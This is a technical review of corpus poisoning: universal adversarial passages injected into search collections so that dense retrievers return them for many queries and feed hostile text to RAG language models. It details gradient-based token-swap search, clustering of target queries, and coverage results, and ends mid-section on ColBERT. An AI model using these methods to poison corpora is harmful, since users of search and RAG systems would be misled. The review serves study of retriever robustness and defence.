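# Universal adversarial passages: how a few injected documents can be retrieved for many queries

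## How embedding search works and why an attacker wants one text for many queries

A universal adversarial passage is a text that someone adds to a searchable collection so that the search system will return it for many different queries. The systems at risk use embedding search, in which a neural network turns every text into a list of numbers and the system compares these lists rather than the words. Search engines use this method, as do many chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the machines that run the system, only a way to get a text into the collection, which anyone can attempt when it includes Wikipedia pages, Reddit comments or the open web. Zhong, Huang and colleagues built the first universal passages for text search in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) and called the attack corpus poisoning,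 because it changes only the collection being searched, the corpus, and leaves the model as it was. They distinguished it from data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the examples that a model learns from.

### How a retriever ranks passages

Older search software matches words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so it works poorly when a passage makes the same point in other words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage about the actor who played the villain Sauron answers it without using the words "bad guy". A model that places "bad guy" near "villain" can still find the passage. The paper's retriever, DPR, had a passage with the answer among its first 20 results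 for 78.4% of test questions from one collection, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

Most of DPR's work happens before anyone asks anything. The software cuts Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words, the passages. One network, the passage encoder, turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, and the software stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, a second network embeds it in the same space, and the system returns the $k$ passages that score highest against it. The score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

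$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the encoders for the query $q$ and the passage $p$. Other retrievers use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that these are the two usual choices because fast search software supports them. The choice matters to an attacker because a passage with a very long vector gets a high dot product with every query that it points even roughly towards, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. If every vector has length 1, the two measures are equal.

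DPR's designers trained the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question, training reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

which falls when the right passage $p^+$ gains on the wrong passages $p_j^-$. All of the wrong passages are real text from the corpus. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on where the encoder places a string of words that nobody would write, and this is probably part of the room that attackers have to work in.

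A network that read the query and passage together could judge the match more finely, but it would have to process every passage again for each new query. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason for embedding the two separately in large collections. Each passage therefore has a single embedding, fixed before any query exists, and is ranked for every query using that embedding. Whether a universal passage can exist depends on how many query embeddings one passage embedding can get close enough to.

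### What happens to the retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the top $k$ passages go to a language model instead of a human reader. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the retriever selects the $k$ texts most similar to the user's query and the software puts them into a prompt with the query and an instruction to answer from those texts. In the paper's experiments $k$ is 5, 10 or 20, so the model receives at most 20 passages per question from a corpus of millions.

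An attack on such a system has to get the hostile text retrieved, and the text must then sway the model. Geng and colleagues build each injected text from two parts, one for each of these tasks. They also tried injecting 100 texts that contained only the instruction to the model, and none reached the top 20 for any target query in any of four corpora. Even when a text is retrieved, it may not sway the model. On one collection, their full attack got a text into the top 5 for 94.2% of the target queries and produced the attacker's answer for 82.2%.

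### The score an injected passage has to beat

How close is close enough? Take a query $q$ and the corpus before anyone has tampered with it, and rank the passages by their similarity to $q$. The score of the passage in place $k$ is the threshold score, which Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, write as $\epsilon_{q,k}$ (with a further index for the corpus). Leaving ties aside, a single injected passage $a$ enters the top $k$ exactly when

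$$\mathrm{sim}(q,a)>\epsilon_{q,k}$$

This holds because at most $k-1$ of the original passages can rank above $a$ if it scores above the threshold, and at least $k$ do if it scores below.

Suppose that $k$ is 3 and the best original passages score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74. An injected passage that scores 0.75 takes third place and displaces the one that scores 0.74, but an injected passage that scores 0.73 is not retrieved. If there are several injected passages, the attack succeeds on the query when the highest-scoring one clears the threshold of 0.74, since only one of them has to be among the results.

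The threshold is high for queries with many close matches in the corpus and low for queries with few. Adding honest passages to the corpus never lowers the threshold, and can raise it only for queries that those passages match well. A larger $k$ lowers it, because the injected passage then has to outscore a lower-ranked passage. With the same 100 texts in a corpus of web passages, Geng and colleagues reached 84.4% of their target queries at $k=5$, 87.4% at $k=10$ and 89.8% at $k=20$.

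Attackers usually cannot compute these thresholds, because that requires knowing the corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume that the attacker cannot read it at all, since a source like Wikipedia changes constantly. Their attack therefore maximises similarity to the target queries without using the thresholds. This is a reasonable approximation, but a passage with higher average similarity is not always retrieved for more queries. If two queries each have a threshold of 0.70, a passage that scores 0.90 on one and 0.60 on the other averages 0.75 but is retrieved for only the first. A passage that scores 0.71 on both has a lower average but is retrieved for both.

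### Why one text should serve many queries

An attacker rarely knows what people will type. Someone who wants to spread a claim about a public figure can guess that users will ask about that person, but can hardly predict their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif took queries from a log of real web searches, and 123 of them concern Harry Potter. One asks who played Cedric, and another asks whether Bellatrix Lestrange is related to Harry. A passage tuned to the first query may not be retrieved for the second.

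Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may have the exact list of target queries, may know only their subject and have a sample of queries about it, or may know almost nothing and have a sample of general queries. A per-query attack, which builds each injected passage for one known query, fits the first case. In the other two, the passage has to work on queries the attacker never saw, so it needs some universality even if the attacker can inject any number of documents.

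Zhong and colleagues needed a separate run on a graphics processor for each adversarial passage, with 5,000 rounds of word replacement. I would not rest the argument on computing time, since an attacker who knows a query can often get a passage retrieved just by copying the query into it. The work of placing passages is harder to avoid. Each document requires an edit, a post or a web page, and gives a moderator or an automatic filter another chance to notice and remove it.

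The budget is the number of passages the attacker may inject. An attacker who writes one document per query needs 2,000 documents to target 2,000 queries, the largest set that Geng and colleagues mention. With a budget of 100, this attack would reach about 5% of the queries, unless its passages were also retrieved for neighbouring queries. To reach all 2,000, each document must serve 20 queries on average, which is harder because one embedding must clear 20 thresholds. When Geng and colleagues kept the budget at 100 and added queries, the share of queries they reached fell steadily.

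The poisoning rate is the budget as a share of the corpus. In a corpus of 8.8 million passages, 100 documents are about 0.0011%, or one in 88,000. Ben-Tov and Sharif print this rate as below 0.001%, which is slightly too low. Even 2,000 documents would be only 0.023%. The rate is hard to interpret without the budget, because the same 100 documents would be 2.8% of a medical collection with 3,633 passages and 0.0002% of the 47.8 million Wikipedia passages that Geng and colleagues assembled. The attacker has to produce 100 documents in both cases, and the difficulty depends on the thresholds, which need not rise in proportion to the size of the corpus.

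### Measuring success

Coverage is the share of target queries with at least one injected passage in the top $k$. For a set of queries $Q$ and a set of injected passages $A$,

$$\mathrm{coverage}_k(A)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{sim}(q,a)>\epsilon_{q,k}\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Zhong and colleagues call this quantity the top-$k$ attack success rate, Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k, and Geng and colleagues call it the retrieval success rate. The value of $k$ differs as well: Zhong and colleagues report mostly the top 20, Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly the top 10.

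The papers differ more in their choice of $Q$. Geng and colleagues measure their main results on the queries that they used to build the attack. Zhong and colleagues build passages from a training set and test them on held-out queries, which is harder because a passage can fit the peculiarities of the queries it was built from and miss others on the same subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif also use held-out queries, except where they assume the attacker knows the exact query. For each subject, they gave the attacker half of the queries and kept the other half for testing. When they compared each test query with its nearest neighbour in the attacker's half, few pairs were as similar as paraphrases of one sentence. Only coverage on held-out queries is good evidence of how well an attack would work on questions the attacker has not seen, so 90% coverage there is a stronger result than 90% on known queries.

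### Test collections and retrievers

Most of the experiments draw on a few public collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia. MS MARCO pairs real search queries with passages from the web. HotpotQA has longer questions, which typically need two Wikipedia passages to answer. BEIR is a wider benchmark that Thakur, Reimers and colleagues introduced in *BEIR* (2021): 18 datasets, among them Natural Questions and HotpotQA, chosen to show how retrievers cope with material they were not trained on. MS MARCO comes alongside as a nineteenth, because most of the retrievers under test had trained on it. In the BEIR versions the three main collections have these sizes:

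| Collection | Passages | Test queries | Average words per query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 9.2 |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 6.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 17.6 |

Corpora with the same name can differ between papers. Geng and colleagues split the documents into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives 10.0 million passages for MS MARCO and 3.7 million for Natural Questions.

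Five retrievers recur. DPR, described above, was trained on questions with known answers. Contriever, from Izacard and colleagues, was trained without labelled pairs and instead treats two random excerpts from the same document as a match during training. A later version, Contriever-MS, was trained further on MS MARCO. Most passages in a corpus have so little to do with a given query that a model learns nothing from rejecting them, so the training of ANCE, from Xiong and colleagues, repeatedly searches the whole corpus for the wrong passages that the current model ranks highest. E5 is a general-purpose model that, according to *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), was trained on text pairs gathered across the web. MiniLM is a small and very popular model with 23 million parameters, compared with roughly 110 million or more for the others, and its embeddings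 have 384 numbers instead of 768. DPR, Contriever and ANCE rank by dot product, while E5 and MiniLM rank by cosine similarity.

Anyone can download all five, so an attacker can have white-box access to them. White-box access means having the retriever's weights, which lets the attacker calculate how changing a word would move a passage's embedding. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit queries and look at the results. Zhong and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif, and Geng and colleagues all assume white-box access in their main experiments. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption by pointing to deployed software that runs on open retrievers and to the more than 300 million downloads of MiniLM from one public repository. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some deployed RAG systems use closed retrievers and leave attacks on those to future work.

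## Before 2023: single-query attacks, universal triggers and natural hubs

When search engines still matched words, spammers tried to make one page rank for many queries. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes two ways of filling such a page. A spammer who repeats a few chosen words gets a high score for queries that contain them. A spammer who adds thousands of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary, gets a low score for a great many queries, because the usual formula counts each word as a share of the page. A word that fills 6 places out of 30 counts 0.2, and a word that appears once in 30,000 counts almost nothing. Adding unrelated words therefore worked best for queries with rare words, where only a couple of legitimate pages matched and a low score was enough to rank.

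Embedding search has no word shares to divide up. A passage has a position, and some positions are close to many queries at once.

### Why some points are near so many others

For a point $x$ in a set, let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, because every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, but the counts can be very unequal. A point with an unusually high count is called a hub. Engineers had already run into problems with hubs in music search, speech recognition and fingerprint matching when Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović explained where hubs come from in *Hubs in Space* (2010).

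They drew 10,000 random points, with each coordinate uniform between 0 and 1, and counted $N_5$ for each point. In 3 dimensions the counts spread fairly evenly around 5, but in 100 dimensions a few points had very high counts. The skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises as the upper tail lengthens, was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

The hubs were the points closest to the centre of the data. If the centre is at zero and $y$ is a random point from the data, the average squared distance from a fixed point $x$ is

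$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|^2$$

so a point near the centre is, on average, nearer to everything. This holds in any number of dimensions, but it matters more when there are many, because the distances between points then become almost equal in relative terms and a small lead moves a point up many lists. With 100 independent normal coordinates, a point at the usual distance from the centre lies about 14.1 from the others on average. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre lies about 13.1 from them. That lead of 1.0 is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the distances themselves, which is about 0.9. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normal data the lead keeps growing with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough.

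In high dimensions, the centre of the data is the best position for an item to be retrieved for many queries, but hardly any items lie near it. An item that someone put there on purpose would therefore have little competition.

Real data usually forms clusters, and in most of the 50 real data sets they examined, hubs lay closer to the centres of clusters than to the centre of the whole data set. The number of coordinates also predicted skewness less well than the number of directions in which the data actually varies. One speech data set had 617 coordinates but a skewness of only 1.1. When they shuffled each column separately, which destroys the dependence between coordinates, the skewness rose to 6.5. A retriever with 768 numbers per embedding may therefore produce weaker hubs than random data of that size. They also found that no hubs appeared in normally distributed data with cosine distance,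 because such data is spread evenly over all directions and no direction is central. Embeddings of real queries cluster by subject, so they are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

These hubs occur naturally among ordinary items. Researchers made hubs deliberately in 2025 and 2026, but an attacker who wants one in a text corpus first has to find words whose embedding is close to the embeddings of many queries.

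### Estimating a word swap from one gradient

An attacker can change the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but can change text only by replacing whole tokens (words or pieces of words). A 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow 1.5 million single swaps, and running the model on each would be very slow. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effect of all the swaps from one run of the model and one gradient calculation.

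Inside the model each token has a vector. The gradient $g$ tells how fast the score changes as the current token's vector $e$ moves in each direction. If the score behaved like a straight line, replacing $e$ with another token's vector $e'$ would change it by

$$\text{predicted gain}=(e'-e)^{\top}g$$

Suppose the gradient is $(0.5,-0.2)$ and the current token's embedding is $(0.2,0.4)$. For the candidate $(0.9,0.1)$, the difference is $(0.7,-0.3)$ and the predicted gain is $0.35+0.06=0.41$. For the candidate $(0.4,-0.9)$, the difference is $(0.2,-1.3)$ and the predicted gain is $0.10+0.26=0.36$.

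The swap with the predicted gain of 0.41 may not be the better one, because the gradient is reliable only for small movements and the two swaps are jumps of length 0.76 and 1.32. Attackers therefore usually shortlist the swaps with the highest predicted gains, run the model on each and keep the one that scores best. If the true gains were 0.10 for the swap predicted at 0.41 and 0.25 for the other, the attacker would keep the other.

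Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip to fool a classifier that reads news articles character by character. Changing 4.2% of the characters was enough on average. When they replaced whole words, they found adversarial versions of only 2% of the film reviews they attacked. But they had required every replacement to be close in meaning to the original word, so that the review would keep its meaning for a reader. Someone who writes a new passage for a corpus has no original to preserve and can drop that requirement. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that better search methods have since overtaken basic HotFlip, though attacks on retrievers kept using it.

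### One phrase for every input

HotFlip changes one text to fool the model on that text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase, the trigger, that would fool a model when joined to any input. They minimised the average loss

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\,f(t;x))\big]$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $x$ is an input, $f(t;x)$ is the model's output for the two joined together, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $\tilde y$. The search begins with a filler word repeated a few times. It joins this to a batch of inputs, averages the gradients over the batch, shortlists swaps by the HotFlip estimate and keeps those with the lowest actual loss on the batch.

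An average gradient doesn't show how the gain is split between inputs. The gradient $(0.5,-0.2)$ in the example could be the average of $(0.9,0)$ for one input and $(0.1,-0.4)$ for another. The candidate with the predicted gain of 0.41 would then gain 0.63 on the first input and 0.19 on the second, while the candidate with 0.36 would gain 0.18 and 0.54. The same problem arises when one passage has to be retrieved for several queries.

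In one task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five triggers, each a single ordinary English word placed in front of the second sentence, each cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to under 2% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. The accuracy of a model that Wallace and colleagues had left out of the search fell from 90.9% to about 1% or less. On contradictory pairs, the triggers lowered the models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. These figures come from test inputs not used in the search, so the triggers generalised to unseen text.

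A classifier, however, classifies each input separately, so the trigger has to be in every input that the attacker wants misclassified. An attacker targeting a thousand film reviews must alter all thousand. Zhong and colleagues point to this as the difference from retrieval, where the software compares each new query with everything in the corpus. One injected passage is therefore a candidate in every search, without any change to the queries or the other passages. But to be retrieved it has to outscore legitimate passages, which a trigger does not have to do.

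Wallace and colleagues came closest to studying retrieval when they attacked models that answer a question from a given paragraph. They added text to the paragraphs and got the answer they wanted for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions on one model. The model had no other paragraph to choose from, so the experiment tested only what happens after a hostile text has reached the model.

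### Raising one document for one query, or a few

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), Song, Rush and Shmatikov attacked the ranking itself. A semantic collision is a text that is unrelated to a query but that a model scores as similar to it. To keep the texts unrelated, they banned the query's content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model rated closest to the query.

At each position, their search starts with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary instead of a real word, so gradients can adjust it smoothly. It then replaces the mixtures with real words from left to right, using the model's actual similarity score to compare the top candidates, and repeats the process until the score stops rising.

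The search experiment used 50 queries and a two-stage system. Word matching picked 1,000 news articles per query, and a BERT model, which reads the query together with each sentence of an article, helped rank them. Inserting collisions into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000 moved almost half of them (49.9%) into the top 10. Collisions generated with a HotFlip search moved none into the top 10, although on a task with only 20 candidates, HotFlip's text ranked first in over 70% of cases. Many of the collisions were gibberish. A version of the method designed to also produce fluent text moved 12.3% of the articles into the top 10.

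Each collision targeted one query, and word matching had already put the article on the shortlist, so the attack was easier than getting a new text retrieved from a corpus of millions. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) had the more modest aim of lowering a document's rank, and they lowered it by several places by changing one to three tokens.

Work on image search had already tried groups of queries. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, altered one image $c$ so that it would rank high for every query in a set $Q$, by minimising

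$$\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\ d(q,c)-d(q,x)\big)$$

where $X$ is the collection and $d$ is the distance between embeddings. Every competitor that is closer to a query than $c$ adds a penalty, so the objective takes account of what the image has to beat. To use it, the attacker must know the collection.

The effect weakened as the number of queries grew. On pictures of handwritten digits, the altered image started halfway down the ranking on average. With the strongest alteration, it rose to the top 2.1% for one query, 9.1% for two, 13.0% for five and 17.9% for ten. On product photographs, its average rank with ten queries was still in the top 1.5%, but in a collection of 10,000 images that would be 150th place, too low for a top-20 list. Zhou and colleagues picked the queries at random, which made the test harder because queries on one subject would lie closer together. They also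 tested an alteration on images they had not used to build it, but they did not test an altered image on new queries.

In the nearest forerunner in text, *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (June 2022), Wang, Lyu and Anand looked for a few tokens that would move documents up or down the rankings for a whole set of queries, using the same kind of averaged search as Wallace and colleagues. They attacked a BERT model that reorders the top 100 results. Three tokens chosen separately for each query and passage lifted web passages from the bottom half into the top 3 on average. Tokens chosen for all the queries together had less effect.

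Wang and colleagues' search for shared tokens also seems to have missed better ones. On one collection, the five tokens it found pushed top documents down by 79 places on average, while the five that appeared most often in the separate attacks pushed them down by 83. These tokens are still triggers, because the attacker has to add them to each document they want to move. The researchers don't describe holding back any queries for testing.

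### A few faces that match many people

The problem of covering many targets with a few items took shape in face recognition. Such a system embeds a photograph and accepts it as a given person if it is similar enough to the stored picture. Researchers in biometrics had long used the name "wolves" for people who are unusually good at passing as others, and had generated artificial fingerprints that match many users. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, did the same with faces. For a set of people $D$ they looked for the face $a$ that maximises

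$$\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(a,x)>\theta\big]$$

This is the coverage formula for a single item, with the same threshold $\theta$ for everybody instead of a separate one for each query. A count gives no useful gradient, so they used an evolutionary search, which generates many faces with an image generator, keeps the best and varies them.

To cover more people, they searched greedily. They found the face that matched the most people, removed those people from the set, and searched again, so each later search counted only people whom no earlier face matched. A candidate that matched three new people would therefore rank above one that matched one new person and four already covered.

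Nine faces made in this way matched 44% to 64% of the 5,749 people used in the search, depending on the recognition system. A single face built from 4,038 people matched 17% to 22% of 1,711 others. Shmelkin and colleagues also tried sorting the people into nine clusters and making one face for each, but with the same optimiser this covered 2 to 12 percentage points fewer people than the greedy method.

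On one system, the nine cluster centres matched 92% of the people when used directly as vectors. When a network turned these vectors into pictures, the best picture matched about 2% of the people, and the system's software recognised only two of the nine pictures as faces. This may be partly because the network was small. Still, a well-placed vector is useful to an attacker only if they can produce a picture, or in the case of text a passage, that the model embeds there.

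Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published faces on six newer recognition models. At a comparable threshold, each face matched only 0.01% to 0.31% of people on average, about as many as a random stranger's photograph would. The rates were this low even on the collection used to build the faces, so the change of model must explain most of the drop. They did not build new faces against the newer models. Shmelkin's group did that for some later models in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), so the retest is evidence that master faces transfer poorly between models, not that they fail in general.

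Terhörst and colleagues also argued from geometry that better models leave less room for master faces. If a model spreads people out perfectly evenly, one face can match at most 12.5% of them in two dimensions and 7.5% in three, and the share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. This limit does not carry over directly to retrieval, because it assumes evenly spread people and a fixed matching distance. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't arise when neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance. Hubs arise when every point has its $k$ nearest neighbours, as every query does in a search engine, and they grow stronger in higher dimensions.

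### The missing test

Wallace and colleagues had tested their triggers on unseen inputs, and Shmelkin and colleagues had tested a face on unseen people, but attacks on text ranking had been tested only on the queries they were built for. None of this work had added a new passage to a corpus and tested it on unseen queries. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2023, applying HotFlip to groups of queries.

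## 2023: the first passages optimised for groups of queries

Zhong and colleagues at Princeton and Tsinghua universities gave their attacker white-box access to the retriever and a large sample of queries. They then measured how often an adversarial passage appeared in the top 20 results for held-out queries.

### Maximising the average over a query set

The attack looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to the queries in a set $Q$:

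$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a')$$

The similarities are dot products, so a longer vector also raises the average. The thresholds don't appear in the formula.

The search starts from a random passage in the corpus and changes it one token at a time. At each step, it takes a batch of 64 queries and picks a random position in the passage. It uses the HotFlip estimate, averaged over the batch, to shortlist 100 replacement tokens for that position. Then it runs the retriever on all 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest actual similarity to the batch. Wallace and colleagues had searched for their triggers in much the same way, but used a classifier's loss instead of similarity.

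Each passage is 50 tokens long and is optimised over 5,000 steps, so the search tries to replace the token at each position about 100 times. A full run tests at most 500,000 versions, a third of the number of single-token swaps available at the first step (1.5 million), so the search probably misses better passages.

The starting text had little effect on coverage, and neither did passage length beyond 20 tokens. With ten passages against Contriever, starting from 50 blank placeholder tokens instead of a real passage lowered coverage from 98.1% to 95.8%. With 50 passages against Contriever-MS, coverage was 63.5% for passages of 10 tokens, 81.6% for 20, 80.9% for 50 and 79.2% for 100. An attacker therefore needs only about a sentence of text. Passages longer than 20 tokens may have done no better because, if the number of search steps stays the same, each position in a longer passage gets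 fewer tries.

### Splitting the queries with k-means

The Natural Questions training set has 132,803 queries, and a single passage would have to suit questions about both basketball and plant biology. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues sorted the queries into one group for each passage they could inject, then ran the search separately for each group. They sorted the queries with k-means, a standard method for dividing points into a chosen number of clusters.

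K-means, as described in Stanford NLP's online textbook, starts by picking some of the points at random as cluster centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points (the centroid), and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, which k-means is designed to minimise.

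Six points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 13, and two clusters start with centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the point at 1 belongs to the first cluster. The other five belong to the second, whose centre moves to their average, 7. The points at 2 and 3 are now nearer to 1 than to 7, so they change cluster, and the centres move to 2 and 10. Nothing changes after that. The total squared distance between the points and their centres falls from 82 after the first round to 16.

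In the attack, the points are the query embeddings. The queries in a group did not always share a subject. One group shown in the paper consists of basketball questions, but another has questions about the number of lakes in New York State, the number of judges on a supreme court and the strength of an earthquake. These questions have similar embeddings because they all ask for a quantity.

k-means can also stop at a poor division. The textbook warns that an unusual point chosen as a first centre often ends up in a cluster by itself, and an attacker would then spend one passage of the budget on a single query. Nor does k-means consider coverage at all. It puts queries together because they are near each other, even if a passage built for another group would already reach them.

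### Coverage per added passage

These are the top-20 results on the 3,452 Natural Questions test queries. The last two columns show the rise in coverage per extra passage.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | Points per extra passage, 1 to 10 | Points per extra passage, 10 to 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 1.54 | 0.03 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 5.78 | 0.71 |
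| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 0.42 | 0.38 |

One passage accounts for nearly all of the attack's success on Contriever. The model retrieves it for about 2,900 of the test queries, and the last 40 passages together add 1.3 percentage points to the success rate.

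With the other four retrievers, by contrast, a single passage is retrieved for almost no queries, but ten passages are retrieved for far more than ten times as many. This is possible because the attacker regroups the queries and builds every passage from scratch for each budget, so a larger budget also gives each passage a narrower group to match. The group is the whole training set with one passage, about 13,300 queries on average with ten, and about 2,700 with fifty. The figures per extra passage therefore compare separate attacks, and don't measure what one more document would add to a corpus that already has the others.

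As the number of injected passages rises from 10 to 50, the number of test queries captured per passage falls for every retriever, though only slightly for the DPR model trained on Natural Questions. When Zhong and colleagues injected 500 passages, 0.019% of that corpus, every single-vector retriever they tested returned an adversarial passage for at least half of the test queries. At exactly half, each passage would account for about 3.5 queries on average. An attack that used a separate passage for each query could target only 14.5% of the test queries with 500 passages.

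At 50 passages, coverage was lower on MS MARCO for all five retrievers. It was only slightly lower for Contriever, at 98.6%, but it was 34.9% instead of 80.9% for Contriever-MS and 11.6% instead of 34.3% for ANCE. This may be because MS MARCO has more than three times as many passages that could appear in the top 20. Its queries may also be harder to group, but the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

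The original paper gives one figure for each setting and does not report the variation between runs. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) repeated the attack five times per setting, with a revised version of the search. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, ten passages reached 78.8% of the queries and fifty reached 94.8%, somewhat below the original figures. On MS MARCO, ten passages reached 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between runs, compared with 92.2% in the original paper. Contriever's high vulnerability is therefore well established, but the share of queries that a few passages can reach depends on details of the attack.

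Another problem, which Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, is that the 2023 experiments assumed control of the tokens themselves. The search produces a list of tokens, but a real attacker can only post text, which the retriever's software splits into tokens again, and the second split can differ from the first. For example, if the search chose "play" and "ing" as two tokens, the posted text would contain "playing", which the software may read as a single token with a different vector.

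They tested the attack with real text on 50 single, known queries, using passages that opened with a fixed message. The passages reached the top 10 for every query on four of nine retrievers. On Contriever, the attack succeeded for 49% of the queries, while copying the query into the passage succeeded for 96%. They attribute such failures mainly to the tokens changing when the software converts the text back into tokens. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high for an attacker who can only post text, at least with this search.

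### The same passages in other collections

Zhong and colleagues next took the 50 passages they had built from Natural Questions to attack Contriever and added them, unchanged, to other corpora. They also tested whether the high coverage came only from test questions that resembled the training questions. To do this, they assigned each test query to the nearest of the 50 clusters and injected only that cluster's passage.

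| Collection | Subject or task | Passages in corpus | All 50 injected | Only the matching one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia questions | 2,681,468 | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia questions | 5,233,329 | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| FEVER | fact checking | 5,416,568 | 97.9% | 82.3% |
| Quora | duplicate questions | 522,391 | 97.2% | 80.2% |
| MS MARCO | web search | 8,841,823 | 95.3% | 76.3% |
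| FiQA | financial questions | 57,638 | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| TREC-COVID | medical research | 171,332 | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| SCIDOCS | predicting citations | 25,657 | 76.1% | 28.6% |
| ArguAna | finding counterarguments | 8,674 | 69.6% | 22.2% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions are also about Wikipedia subjects, the matching passage is nearly always enough. On SCIDOCS, removing the other 49 passages lowers coverage by 47.5 points. This means that for almost half of the queries, the only passages that reached the top 20 were built for other groups of questions, which resemblance to the training questions can't explain.

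An attacker may not get the same results with other retrievers. These figures are all for Contriever, where one passage already reached 84.2% of the queries in the original collection. A passage that ranks high for nearly every query will do so in a new corpus too. For a retriever where each passage reaches only its own group of queries, the last column may be the better guide. TREC-COVID also has only 50 test queries, so each one accounts for two percentage points.

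Fifty passages make up 0.002% of the Natural Questions corpus but nearly 0.6% of ArguAna, where coverage was lowest. The difference in subject and type of query evidently mattered more than the attacker's share of the corpus.

### The same passages on other retrievers

Passages built against one retriever hardly worked on another. Those built against Contriever had coverage below 0.5% on Contriever-MS, the same model after further training, and coverage between unrelated models was zero. Li and colleagues found the same in 2026 when they tested passages built for each of eight retrievers on the other seven. They never got above 1%, even when the target was Contriever.

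Any competent retriever gives a real passage about basketball a high score for basketball questions, because all retrievers learn from similar text. The optimised passages have no such shared meaning, since the search chose their tokens for their effect on one model's embeddings, and even moderate retraining seems to change that effect. Zhong and colleagues concluded that an attacker without the model's weights could not easily use a substitute model to build passages that work against the target model.

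### Why ColBERT and BM25 resisted

ColBERT is a retriever that keeps a vector for every token instead of one vector for the whole passage. To score a passage, it takes each token of the query, finds the passage token that matches it best, and adds up these best matches:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\sum_i\max_j\ q_i^{\top}p_j$$

Here $q_i$ and $p_j$ are the vectors of the query and passage tokens. With 50 passages, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of the Natural Questions test queries when each passage had 50 tokens, and on 20.1% when each had 250.

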